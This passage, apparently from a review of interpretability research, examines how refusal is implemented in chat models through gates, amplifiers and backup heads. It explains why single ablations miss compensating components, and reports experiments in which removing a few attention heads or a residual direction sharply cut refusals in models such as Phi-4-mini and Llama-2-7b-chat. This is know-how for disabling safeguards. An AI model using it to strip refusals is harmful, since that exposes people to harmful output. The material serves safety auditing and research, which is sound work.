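None of the methods so far detects the backup. It writes zero on both prompts, so its DLA and attribution patching score are zero, and neither removing it nor swapping its activation in either direction has any effect. But if the gate fails, only the backup keeps the model refusing. If fine-tuning damaged the backup, the model would go on refusing as before, and an auditor would have no sign that its refusals now depended on the gate alone.

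The backup can replace the gate only when the request contains the separate sign of harm that the backup responds to. Suppose someone rewords the request to remove that sign but still trigger the gate. The intact model refuses with the same score of 2.85, but removing the gate now lowers the score to −2. A single ablation measures what the rest of the model can do without a component on the prompts tested, so it can't show that the component is idle or that the model can replace it in every setting.

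Rushing and Nanda's formula measures self-repair correctly for the amplifiers. Removing all four lowers the score by 1.8 and their direct effect by 4.8, so self-repair is 3, exactly what the backup writes. For the gate, the formula gives −1.85 − (−0.05) = −1.8, although the backup wrote the same 3. Rushing and Nanda interpret a negative value for a component with a positive direct effect as damage to later components. Removing the gate does damage the amplifiers, but the negative value hides the backup's repair. The formula is a poor test for gates because it can't separate damage from repair when a component acts mostly through others.

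Gradients overestimate the gate's effect here, whereas they underestimated effects when the amplifiers were saturated. In the intact model the amplifiers' sum is well above 3, so a small change to the gate doesn't affect the backup. Attribution patching therefore gives the gate a score of 4.85, though removing it has an effect of only 1.85. When an attribution patching score greatly exceeds the measured effect, compensation is one possible reason.

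### Causes that hide one another

Mueller argues that such failures follow from the definition of cause that interventions rely on, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's arrives after the bottle has broken, they call it preemption, because her throw kept his from having any effect.

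The amplifiers are a case of overdetermination if the outcome measured is whether the model refuses. Any two keep the refusal score above zero, even without the backup, so removing any one doesn't change the outcome, and an auditor who recorded only refusals would dismiss all four. Measuring the score would reveal their effects, because removing any one lowers it by 1.2. Mueller acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up like this, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers often keep only components whose effect passes some threshold, which turns a graded measure back into a yes-or-no one. And with the backup in place, the score stops changing once two amplifiers are gone, so removing the other two leaves it at 1.05.

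Redundancy of this kind can also make a circuit search return different results each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a text-copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with common or rare tokens and repeating each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but tests found no reliable difference in what they computed. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search removes connections that the model can lose with little harm. If two routes can do the same job, a small difference in the prompts may decide which one the search keeps. A connection's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

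The gate and its backup are a case of preemption, since the gate's activity keeps the backup inactive. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the active cause and miss the inactive one. Here, ablating the gate lowers the refusal score by 1.85, but the model still refuses, so ablation detects the gate only when measured by the score. Ablation finds the active cause only if the compensation is incomplete. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even after partial repair, though a cutoff could misclassify borderline ones.

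### Dependence that doesn't carry through

Mueller also argues that C doesn't necessarily depend on A, even if B depends on A and C depends on B. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen.

In the example, each of the four amplifiers depends entirely on the gate, and removing any one of them lowers the refusal score by 1.2. If we add these four effects to the gate's direct effect of 0.05, we would expect removing the gate to lower the score by 4.85. That was correct before the backup existed, but now the score falls by only 1.85. The prediction fails because removing one amplifier at a time never activates the backup. Removing all four together lowers the score by 1.8, and adding 0.05 gives the correct 1.85.

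Grouping works here because everything the gate does, apart from its small direct effect, passes through the amplifiers. Mueller cites a similar condition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, that dependence carries through from A to C if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Suppose instead that the backup reads the gate and writes 3 × (1 − g) on harmful prompts. Removing the gate then leaves a score of 1, so the model still refuses. But if we remove three amplifiers while the gate is on, the backup writes nothing and the score is −0.75, so the model most likely answers. The refusal therefore doesn't depend on the gate, even though it depends on the amplifiers and they depend on the gate.

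Mueller thinks that few neurons or heads are bottlenecks in Halpern's sense, because information can take many routes around them. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much. He therefore recommends treating each traced connection as a local fact by default. An auditor who has shown that a gate drives an amplifier, and that the amplifier drives refusal, still has to test whether the gate drives refusal by removing it and measuring refusal directly.

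### Why models compensate

Models can compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use, which is surprising. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would make spares useful even without dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, iterative inference, in which each layer refines a running estimate and several heads can do the same task. The earliest of these heads does the task and adds a signal to the residual stream marking it as done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and the next head does the task instead.

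Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in the name-completion heads. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read, the backups began copying names. The backups also copied names in other kinds of text, so their role isn't limited to replacing ablated heads. But Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of repair for induction heads or for the heads that mark each token with the one before it.

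Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They asked four chat models whether factual statements were true and found that one or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed their signal in steps, from normal, through neutral, to the value for the opposite verdict. A component that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat for a while and then jump. What they saw was closer to a straight line:

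contribution = fixed part + slope × signal

Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they already worked against the signal in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. On this account, removing a component releases an existing opposing force rather than activating a replacement. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name circuit were also counterweights.

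The evidence covers the name circuit and a true-or-false task whose verdict is read at a single token, and smooth curves other than a straight line would also fit it. Still, whether a backup switches on or responds gradually matters in practice. The backup in the example is a switch that writes nothing until two amplifiers are gone. A counterweight that wrote 3 − 0.625 × the amplifiers' sum on harmful prompts would match it at both ends, writing 0 in the intact model and 3 without the gate. But it would respond as soon as the first amplifier weakened, so an auditor could detect it by turning the gate down slightly. Attribution patching would also include this response and give the gate the correct score, 1.85.

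Compensation also occurs when researchers degrade components without removing them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in Pythia-410M after the researchers stored the weights of important attention heads at only 4 bits of precision, a common way to shrink a model. They deliberately calibrated the compression badly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary compression. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, they measured 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 of which came from changes in other heads and MLP layers.

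### Removing groups

The most direct remedy is to remove components together. In the example, removing both the gate and the backup reveals an effect that removing either one alone does not. Researchers have removed refusal heads as a group in the chat model Phi-4-mini, and other researchers have found redundant sets of refusal weights.

Choosing which group to ablate is difficult because there are too many to test them all. Qwen3-8B's attention heads form about 254 million groups of three, and the number of possible groups of any size doubles with every head. Even the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit have 67 million subsets. A complete circuit should respond to the removal of any subset as the full model does, so *Interpretability in the Wild* tested a selection of them. The circuit and the model agreed well when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But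 when they built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, they found mismatches as large as 87% of the original logit difference. Testing only a few sampled groups can therefore miss large mismatches.

### Interaction terms

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For the gate and the backup, the joint effect is 4.85 and the separate effects are 1.85 and 0, so the interaction is 3. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of removing any group is the sum of its members' separate effects plus the interactions of every pair, every group of three, and so on.

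Testing only pairs can miss a backup. If we remove one amplifier together with the backup, the score falls by 1.2, the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is zero. The same is true for every amplifier. The backup first shows up as a three-way interaction of 0.6, when we remove it with two amplifiers. The effects of groups can also cancel. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the name task's logit difference less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

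A cheaper interaction needs only the two swaps that measure necessity and sufficiency. Write Y for the refusal score:

interaction = Y(harmful) − Y(harmful, gate swapped) − Y(harmless, gate swapped) + Y(harmless)

For the gate, the interaction is 2.85 − 1 − 2.85 − 2 = −3. Inserting the gate's activation gains 4.85, removing it loses only 1.85, and the backup supplies the difference. A negative interaction suggests that something else compensates for the component, while a positive one suggests that the component's effect depends on the rest of the model, as in an AND gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative value for one of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and a positive one for a head that suppresses the repeated name. Calculating the interaction requires no extra computation once both swaps are done, but it doesn't identify the backup, whose own interaction is zero.

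The two swaps can also rank components very differently. On the name task with unrelated names in the second prompt, their rankings had a correlation of 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a grammar task in which one word changed from singular to plural, the rankings of GPT-2's heads were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. The rankings disagree less when the two prompts are closely matched, because interactions tend to shrink as the change in activation gets smaller.

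### Searching for the backup

If an auditor already suspects a gate, the search becomes much smaller. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the known components first and then measure how much more each remaining one matters:

growth = effect of removing it without the gate − effect of removing it with the gate present

The backup's growth is 3 − 0 = 3. An amplifier's growth is 0 − 1.2 = −1.2, because it has nothing left to amplify. For one known gate in Qwen3-8B, ranking every other head would take 2,304 runs per prompt, far fewer than testing every pair of heads.

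Gong and colleagues tried this on the three name movers in GPT-2 small and their eight documented backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone and 50% by chance. The figure fell from 94% to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

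They then tested whether the heads they had found were doing the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing is a useful check, but it has to be selective, because freezing everything after a gate would block both the backup and the amplifiers, leaving only the gate's direct effect of 0.05.

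Ahmad and colleagues' account also describes the documented backups better than Gong and colleagues' term "dormant" does. The backups together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

Results outside this circuit are weaker. Growth agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method also has to start from a known set of components, so it can find the backup for a known gate but cannot discover new gates.

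Another approach is to remove a whole circuit and run the original search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for the circuits that four models use to choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause, as in "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". Each removed circuit had recovered at least 85% of the behaviour, but the best replacement the second search found recovered less than 0.1%.

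Punzo and colleagues conclude that there was no strong, compact backup, but allow that their search could have missed a more widely distributed one. Removing the circuit may also have disabled a backup. The highest-scoring connections included the one from the input to the first MLP layer, and a backup that needed the same early information would have failed along with the circuit. An auditor looking for a backup for refusal would therefore do better to remove only the suspected gate and leave intact the early processing that a backup might share.

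## A refusal gate with under one percent of the direct contribution

The gates and amplifiers in the examples so far were fictional. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for real gates, which are attention heads that barely push toward refusal themselves but influence later heads that do. Frank reported a likely gate in each of three chat models and weaker candidates in nine more. The October 2026 revision of the paper makes weaker claims about these heads than an earlier abstract did.

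### From recognising a topic to refusing it

The search began with political censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of nine open-weight models to separate questions that are politically sensitive in China from comparable questions about other subjects. The classifiers were right on every prompt in every model, but so were classifiers that separated food from technology and classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 prompts are too few to constrain a classifier with thousands of weights. A harder test left out a whole subject, such as Tibet, during training. In eight models, average accuracy on the missing subject was still 94% to 100% at the best layer, so these models represent political sensitivity as a general property.

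Models use that information differently. When asked about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, one model wrote propaganda, one answered factually, one made things up and one deflected. Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned link between recognising a subject and choosing how to respond. Removing the direction that marks political sensitivity from the residual stream ended the censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models. *How Alignment Routes* tries to find the components involved, which that result didn't identify.

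The study uses two sets of matched prompt pairs. The political set has 120 pairs, eight on each of 15 subjects. One pair is a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Another is the question of whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and the same question about Vladimir Putin. The safety set pairs 120 harmful requests, 88 of them from the public benchmark HarmBench, with harmless requests of the same form. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found the candidate gate using 24 political pairs, then tested it on 32 more provocative ones and on the full set of 120.

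### Four measurements in Qwen3-8B

Frank first computed the matched DLA of all 1,152 attention heads. Heads in the last eight layers, 28 to 35, ranked highest. L17.H17, later identified as the candidate gate, ranked 149th on 24 pairs and 292nd on 120. The exact choice of target tokens doesn't explain this low rank, since the head ranked between 277th and 314th under four closely related versions of the score.

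The next experiment used the exaggerated removal described earlier and measured the likelihood of the model's benign answer after the sensitive question. Layers 22 and 23 now contained 13 of the top 20 heads. Removing L22.H7 had the largest effect, raising the benign answer's log-probability by 0.137 nats (natural-log units) per token, which made the average token about 15% more likely. L17.H17 ranked sixth.

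Frank swapped the activation of each of the ten highest-ranked heads from this stage between the two prompts of a pair, keeping the same endpoint. L17.H17 had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%), both as shares of the gap in the benign answer's likelihood. L22.H7 had a necessity of about 0.8%.

Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier. The reasoning is that an amplifier has nothing to strengthen on a benign prompt, so inserting its activation there should have less effect than inserting the trigger's. This is only a rule of thumb, since a late component can also be highly sufficient, as C was in the earlier AND-gate example.

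The combined effect is very unlikely to be noise. In the sign-flipping check described earlier, the product of L17.H17's average necessity and average sufficiency was higher than any product in the 10,000 flipped versions. It was 41 times the average of the highest product in each version.

Frank set L17.H17's output to zero and recomputed the DLA of six later heads. Five of them contributed less to refusal, and the sixth, L22.H6, contributed more. L22.H5's contribution fell the most, by 26%, and L22.H7's fell by 17%.

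The attention patterns fit this account. L17.H17 attends mostly to the politically sensitive words on sensitive prompts, and to punctuation on the matched benign prompts. The heads in layers 22 and 23 attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably don't get the prompt's subject directly from its words.

Frank's results also help explain why DLA ranks the gate so low. When Frank scored heads in the first 18 layers by how much they wrote along the direction that separates sensitive from benign prompts, L17.H17 ranked second. L17.H17 therefore writes strongly along a direction that later layers may use, but little of its output lies along the direction from answer tokens to refusal tokens. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different task. Removing the learned features with the highest DLA had no measurable effect, but removing features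 with negative DLA changed the model's answers.

### Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

Frank repeated all four measurements in two smaller models. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the candidate gate is L13.H7, with a necessity of 3.4%. In Google's Gemma-2-2B it is L13.H2, with a necessity of 8.4%, the highest in the study. Unlike L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, both heads also had the largest effect in the exaggerated removal, at 1.42 and 1.02 nats per token.

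The table gives the change in each later head's DLA when Frank knocked out the candidate gate, averaged over 120 pairs. A negative number means a weaker push toward refusal.

| Model | Later head | Change in DLA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L22.H7 | −0.0280 | −0.0365 to −0.0199 |
| Qwen3-8B | L23.H2 | −0.0197 | −0.0275 to −0.0124 |
| Qwen3-8B | L22.H5 | −0.0057 | −0.0096 to −0.0018 |
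| Qwen3-8B | L22.H4 | −0.0039 | −0.0076 to −0.0003 |
| Qwen3-8B | L23.H3 | −0.0024 | −0.0047 to −0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B | L22.H6 | +0.0183 | +0.0130 to +0.0238 |
| Phi-4-mini | L29.H18 | −0.2574 | −0.3393 to −0.1795 |
| Phi-4-mini | L26.H9 | −0.1921 | −0.3862 to −0.0486 |
| Phi-4-mini | L26.H11 | −0.1465 | −0.2349 to −0.0674 |
| Phi-4-mini | L27.H19 | −0.0155 | −0.0627 to +0.0317 |
| Phi-4-mini | L16.H13 | +0.0602 | +0.0158 to +0.1035 |
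| Gemma-2-2B | L15.H2 | −0.0097 | −0.0117 to −0.0076 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L16.H1 | −0.0049 | −0.0079 to −0.0019 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L15.H7 | +0.0033 | +0.0019 to +0.0048 |

Three of the five heads in Phi-4-mini clearly weakened, as did two of the three in Gemma-2-2B. An earlier version of the paper counted three of five in Gemma, but two of those five heads run before the gate and can't depend on it. One of those two showed a spurious drop of 0.0010, and the two real drops in Gemma are about five and nine times as large.

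In every model, at least one later head strengthened. In Qwen3-8B, L22.H6 gained 0.018, offsetting about 30% of the five losses, which total 0.060. This could be self-repair, or L22.H6 may normally read the gate's signal and counteract it, like the counterweights described by Ahmad and colleagues.

The net changes are about −0.04 in Qwen3-8B, −0.55 in Phi-4-mini and −0.01 in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's gate therefore has the highest necessity but the smallest measured effect on later heads. The two measures may diverge because most of the gate's influence reaches the output through components Frank didn't include in the knockout measurement, or because the likelihood of a benign answer depends on much more than refusal.

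### Who writes the refusal

In the fictional example, the four amplifiers supplied 99% of the push toward refusal. In Qwen3-8B, each amplifier, like the gate, supplies less than 1% of the difference in refusal score. Most of the direct push comes from many heads in the last layers and from MLP layers. Even if the gate drives the amplifiers, it remains to be shown how much those heads and MLP layers depend on the amplifiers, and whether they therefore depend on the gate. Dependence was not transitive in Mueller's hiker example.

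The MLP layers' direct share was about 23% on the 120 varied political pairs and about 61% on prompts that all concerned one subject. This may be because different subjects use different MLP neurons, whose contributions partly cancel when averaged over many subjects. Given Weng and colleagues' results on late MLP layers, the 23% figure may not apply to safety refusals.

Frank swapped activations again to test whether the gate matters less where MLP layers contribute more, this time measuring how far the model's combined outputs moved along the direction that separates sensitive from benign prompts. Swapping one of the top MLP layers moved the outputs by 5.2 to 8.7 on average. Swapping the gate moved them by 1.84 on the half of the prompts with the higher MLP share and by 2.22 on the other half. Frank concludes that a large MLP share doesn't eliminate the gate's effect.

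These figures are averages of absolute changes, so they don't measure whether the swaps push consistently toward refusal. If a swap moved half the prompts up by 2 and the other half down by 2, the average absolute change would be 2 even though the changes cancel out. The comparison does show that the gate still affects the model's internal state on prompts where MLP layers write most of the signal, but not that it makes refusals more likely there.

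### Nine models with only a screen

Frank also searched for candidate gates in nine other models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This search used DLA, the exaggerated removal and swaps on 120 pairs, but no knockouts or generated replies.

| Model | Candidate from swaps | Necessity | Largest effect in exaggerated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 3.0% | L23.H15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 2.4% | L18.H15 |
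| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 1.0% | L31.H25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 1.9% | L24.H7 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 4.7% | L19.H23 |
| Phi-4 | L38.H25 | 2.6% | L24.H15 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 3.2% | L56.H3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 2.0% | L23.H48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 1.3% | L77.H5 |

The table doesn't support an earlier abstract's claim that the same gate and amplifier pattern appears in twelve models. The candidate heads in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B are in the last layer. Only the final MLP layer comes after them, so they can't be gates for later attention heads.

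The selection rule is also looser than the definition of a trigger. Frank picked the tested head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head can be selected even if one of the two is negative. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head, L26.H40, had slightly negative sufficiency. Another screen of the same model produced a different candidate, L77.H47, with a necessity of 1.3%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate changed from L13.H18 with 16 pairs to L27.H1 with 120.

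The screen does show that single heads have small effects in all of these models. In each of four model families, the exaggerated removal also has a smaller effect in the larger model. In Qwen2.5, the largest effect falls from 0.906 nats per token in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.016 in the 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models may spread the same computation over more heads, although these measurements don't test that directly.

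### What the 1.13% is a share of

The swaps measure the likelihood of a benign answer, which isn't the same as the likelihood of not refusing. An answer about the Berlin Wall is a poor reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, so it would be unlikely even if the model had never learned to refuse. The gap in likelihood between the two prompts therefore reflects the change of subject as well as any refusal.

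The change of subject between the prompts could make the test understate or overstate the gate's importance. A head that dealt only with refusal could not close the part of the gap that comes from the change of subject, so its share of the refusal itself could be well above 1.13%. But a head that only carried the subject of the question to later layers would also pass the test, because its activation from the benign prompt would make the Berlin Wall answer more likely after the Tiananmen prompt without affecting any refusal. L17.H17 attends to the sensitive words, as such a head would.

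Frank's test statistic makes the absolute size of the effect easier to judge. It is the product of the average necessity and the average sufficiency, and it equals 0.000918 when both are in nats per token. Combined with the two percentages, this implies an average gap of about 4.9 nats. A typical token of the benign answer is therefore roughly 130 times less likely after the sensitive prompt than after the benign one, and swapping the gate makes it about 6% more likely.

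Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, by a majority vote of three AI judges. Eight were the Tiananmen prompts and one was about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. On other subjects, the model mostly answered factually or with a slant toward the government's position. The count depends on who judges, since two people independently marked 22 and 44 of the replies to the same prompts as refusals.

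The random sign flips make it unlikely that the whole effect came from the nine clear refusals, so it must extend to prompts that the model evaded or answered. If those nine pairs were responsible, about one flip in 512 would keep all nine signs positive, and up to 20 of the 10,000 flipped versions should have come close to the real result or exceeded it, but none did. Without this check, an average over 120 pairs could hide a large effect on those few refusals. If the whole effect came from the eight Tiananmen pairs, and their gaps were of average size, swapping the gate would close about 17% of the gap on each.

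L17.H17 may well influence how the model handles political subjects in general, including whether it refuses. Frank's results for other Qwen models show that refusal and political slant can change separately. On 24 sensitive prompts, refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5-7B to 33% in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. Over the same generations, an AI judge's score for slanted answers rose from 2.62 to 5.0, the top of the scale. The Qwen3.5 models still have a learned policy on politics, although they have no political refusals for a gate to trigger.

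### Heads that Frank didn't swap

Frank swapped only the 10 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads whose exaggerated removal had the largest effect on the 24 discovery pairs. L17.H17 is the strongest candidate among those ten, but it may not be the strongest in the model. A gate could have scored low at the removal stage, and so never been swapped, if its signal lay outside the chosen direction or if another component compensated for its removal.

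The knockout has one small control, the comparison with ten random heads mentioned earlier. Knocking those out weakened the later heads by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, compared with 10.5% for L17.H17. If L17.H17 were no different from the other ten, it would have a one in eleven chance of ranking first, so its rank alone is modest evidence. Its effect is also about three standard deviations above their average, which is more persuasive.

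Judging by the random heads, an arbitrary head at that depth would produce more than a third of the gate's average effect, perhaps by shrinking the residual stream or disturbing unrelated inputs. A stricter control would use heads that write equally large outputs, or the other nine candidates, to show whether L17.H17 has a special relationship to the later heads or is just one of a group of influential heads.

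### Removing heads while the model writes

The most direct evidence about refusals comes from Phi-4-mini. Frank had the model reply to 120 harmful requests in six conditions, which differed in the heads removed. People then judged whether 33 replies per condition were refusals, without knowing which heads Frank had removed. Two annotators agreed on 194 of the 198 replies, and a third settled the other four.

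| Heads removed | Refusals out of 33 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | |
| L13.H7, the candidate gate | 32 | −3 (−15 to +8) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 | −9 (−24 to +3) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 | −9 (−24 to +3) |
| Ten top-ranked heads across layers | 8 | −76 (−87 to −56) |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 | −58 (−73 to −38) |

Removing the candidate gate made almost no difference. The interval includes a drop of up to 15 percentage points, so the head might matter for some requests, but Phi-4-mini doesn't need it for most refusals. The same head had the model's highest necessity in the swaps, and knocking it out weakened three later heads in Frank's experiment.

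The refusals may have survived because removing the gate lowered the refusal score but left it well above the point where the model answers, or because other heads compensated. Counting refusals can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the refusal score under each condition could. The score would fall noticeably in the first case and stay close to its original value if compensation were nearly complete.

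Removing ten heads across layers had a much larger effect. Of the 15 prompts with scored replies both with and without the ten heads, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal. The model had refused all 15 to begin with, so none could change the other way. The effect is far too large to be chance. But Frank didn't remove ten random heads for comparison, and the annotators recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop reflects a specific loss of refusal and how much reflects general damage to the model.

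Removing the group of 26 heads lowered refusals less than removing the group of ten. The larger group may have included heads that work against refusal, so removing them partly offset the loss of the others. With 33 replies in each condition, the difference between 8 and 14 could also be due to chance.

These scored replies are a subset of the 720 the model wrote. Frank reduced the plan after the first annotator had attempted 320, then chose a balanced subset without looking at the individual labels or the text of the replies. This protects against the most obvious kinds of bias, but it is weaker than fixing the sample in advance.

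Frank also measured how far an intervention moved the residual stream along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and checked whether this shift predicted which replies would stop being refusals. The shift's correlation with refusal was 0.43 across all conditions and −0.09 within conditions, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22 for the latter. The within-condition estimate is imprecise because refusals hardly varied in three of the five conditions. The shift distinguished strong interventions from weak ones, but did not usefully predict which requests the model would refuse under a given intervention.

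In Gemma-2-2B, Frank removed whole groups of heads from all the layers that the analysis had singled out. Refusals, counted by a simple automated check, fell only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, even though this model's gate had the highest necessity of any in the study.

Frank didn't measure how removing L17.H17 alone affects the number of refusals in Qwen3-8B's replies. The closest experiment changed the signal in the residual stream just before the gate's layer. Subtracting the direction for political sensitivity reduced refusals on the eight Tiananmen prompts from eight to zero as the dose increased. Adding it on benign prompts caused refusals for some subjects but not others. At the highest dose, the model refused 75% of the benign prompts matched to questions about Chinese party politics and none of those matched to questions about Hong Kong.

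This shows that the signal available to the gate can control refusals. But a change in the residual stream reaches all components in later layers, including MLP layers that carry more of the signal than the gate does. The refusals might disappear just as completely if L17.H17 did not respond to the change.

### What "causally necessary" can mean

In the abstract that the machine-learning conference ICML still lists for the paper, Frank calls the gate "causally necessary" on the basis of the swaps and the knockout. In the October 2026 revision, Frank calls L17.H17 the strongest trigger candidate among the ten heads tested and says that the internal measurements don't replace tests on generated replies.

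The later wording is more accurate. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their main example of how claims can go further than the evidence. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, they accept that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. They compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports.

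By that standard, the Qwen3-8B result supports an even narrower claim, because neither experiment measured refusal. The swaps measured the likelihood of a benign answer, and the knockout measured the contributions of later heads. Frank showed that L17.H17 affects both quantities, and that a DLA ranking would have given an auditor no reason to examine it. The claim is also limited to questions about Chinese politics because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts used to obtain them.

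Joshi and colleagues treat a component as necessary for a particular prompt if the model would have responded differently without it. Such counterfactuals are hard to test in medicine because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the head. Once the details of the intervention are fixed, the researcher can measure its effect on each prompt. In Phi-4-mini, 32 of 33 replies were still refusals after the gate was removed.

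These gates can therefore be called "causally necessary" only in the graded sense that removing one slightly reduces a specified internal quantity. In the ordinary sense, the term means that refusal fails without the head. The evidence from Phi-4-mini counts against that, and the question remains open for Qwen3-8B. Testing it would require knocking out L17.H17 while Qwen3-8B writes its replies, with random heads removed for comparison, on many more prompts that the model reliably refuses. The nine clear refusals in the political set are too few, because even if all nine survived, the head could still be necessary for about a quarter of such refusals.

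## Other experiments that rank and remove refusal components

Removing Frank's candidate gate from Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals in place. Other researchers have removed single heads, groups of heads, weight rows, learned features and whole directions, with results ranging from no change to an almost complete loss of refusal. The results vary partly because the experiments removed different types and numbers of components, and partly because they measured different endpoints.

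### Attention heads

Disabling a single attention head had a very large effect in Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave each head a score, called Ships, based on how much disabling it changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request. Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of requests that got a harmful reply from 4% to 64%, averaged over three sets of prompts. In Vicuna-7B, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

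A version of Ships that picks one head for a whole set of requests still raised the rate to 72%, so choosing a new head for every request does not seem to explain the size of the effect. A related search, Sahara, adds heads to a group one at a time, and disabling the resulting groups weakened refusal further.

The way Zhou and colleagues disabled the heads matters more, because their 64% result probably overstates how much refusal depends on what the head normally writes. For that result, they forced the head to attend equally to every position it could read, so its output blended the whole prompt. Shrinking the head's output to almost nothing had a smaller effect in both models. If later layers did worse with a blended output than with almost none, some of the lost refusals probably came from false information in the blend, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

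The contrast with Phi-4-mini could come from differences in the models, the choice of head or the intervention. Zhou and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the start of the reply to a harmful request. Frank chose the gate by its effect on the likelihood of a benign answer, then set the gate's output to zero. A null result from 2026 is closer to Frank's. No single head or layer was selectively necessary for the behaviour under study.

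Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for a chain of components in six chat models. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, which makes one request harmful and the other harmless. "Detection heads" attend more to the harmful word than to the harmless one. "Refusal heads" and "safety neurons" are the heads and neurons whose output, while the model writes a refusal, points most strongly in the direction from ordinary answers to refusals.

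When Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of all heads in order of detection score, the refusal heads' output along that direction dropped sharply. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads changed it little on average over ten draws. Removing safety neurons had an even larger effect than removing detection heads.

They also swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts of each pair. The table gives the necessity and sufficiency of the detection heads as a group, measured by the effect on the refusal heads' output.

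| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Sufficiency is higher than necessity in every model. This pattern resembles an OR gate, where any one input is enough, so the refusal heads probably get similar information from other components too.

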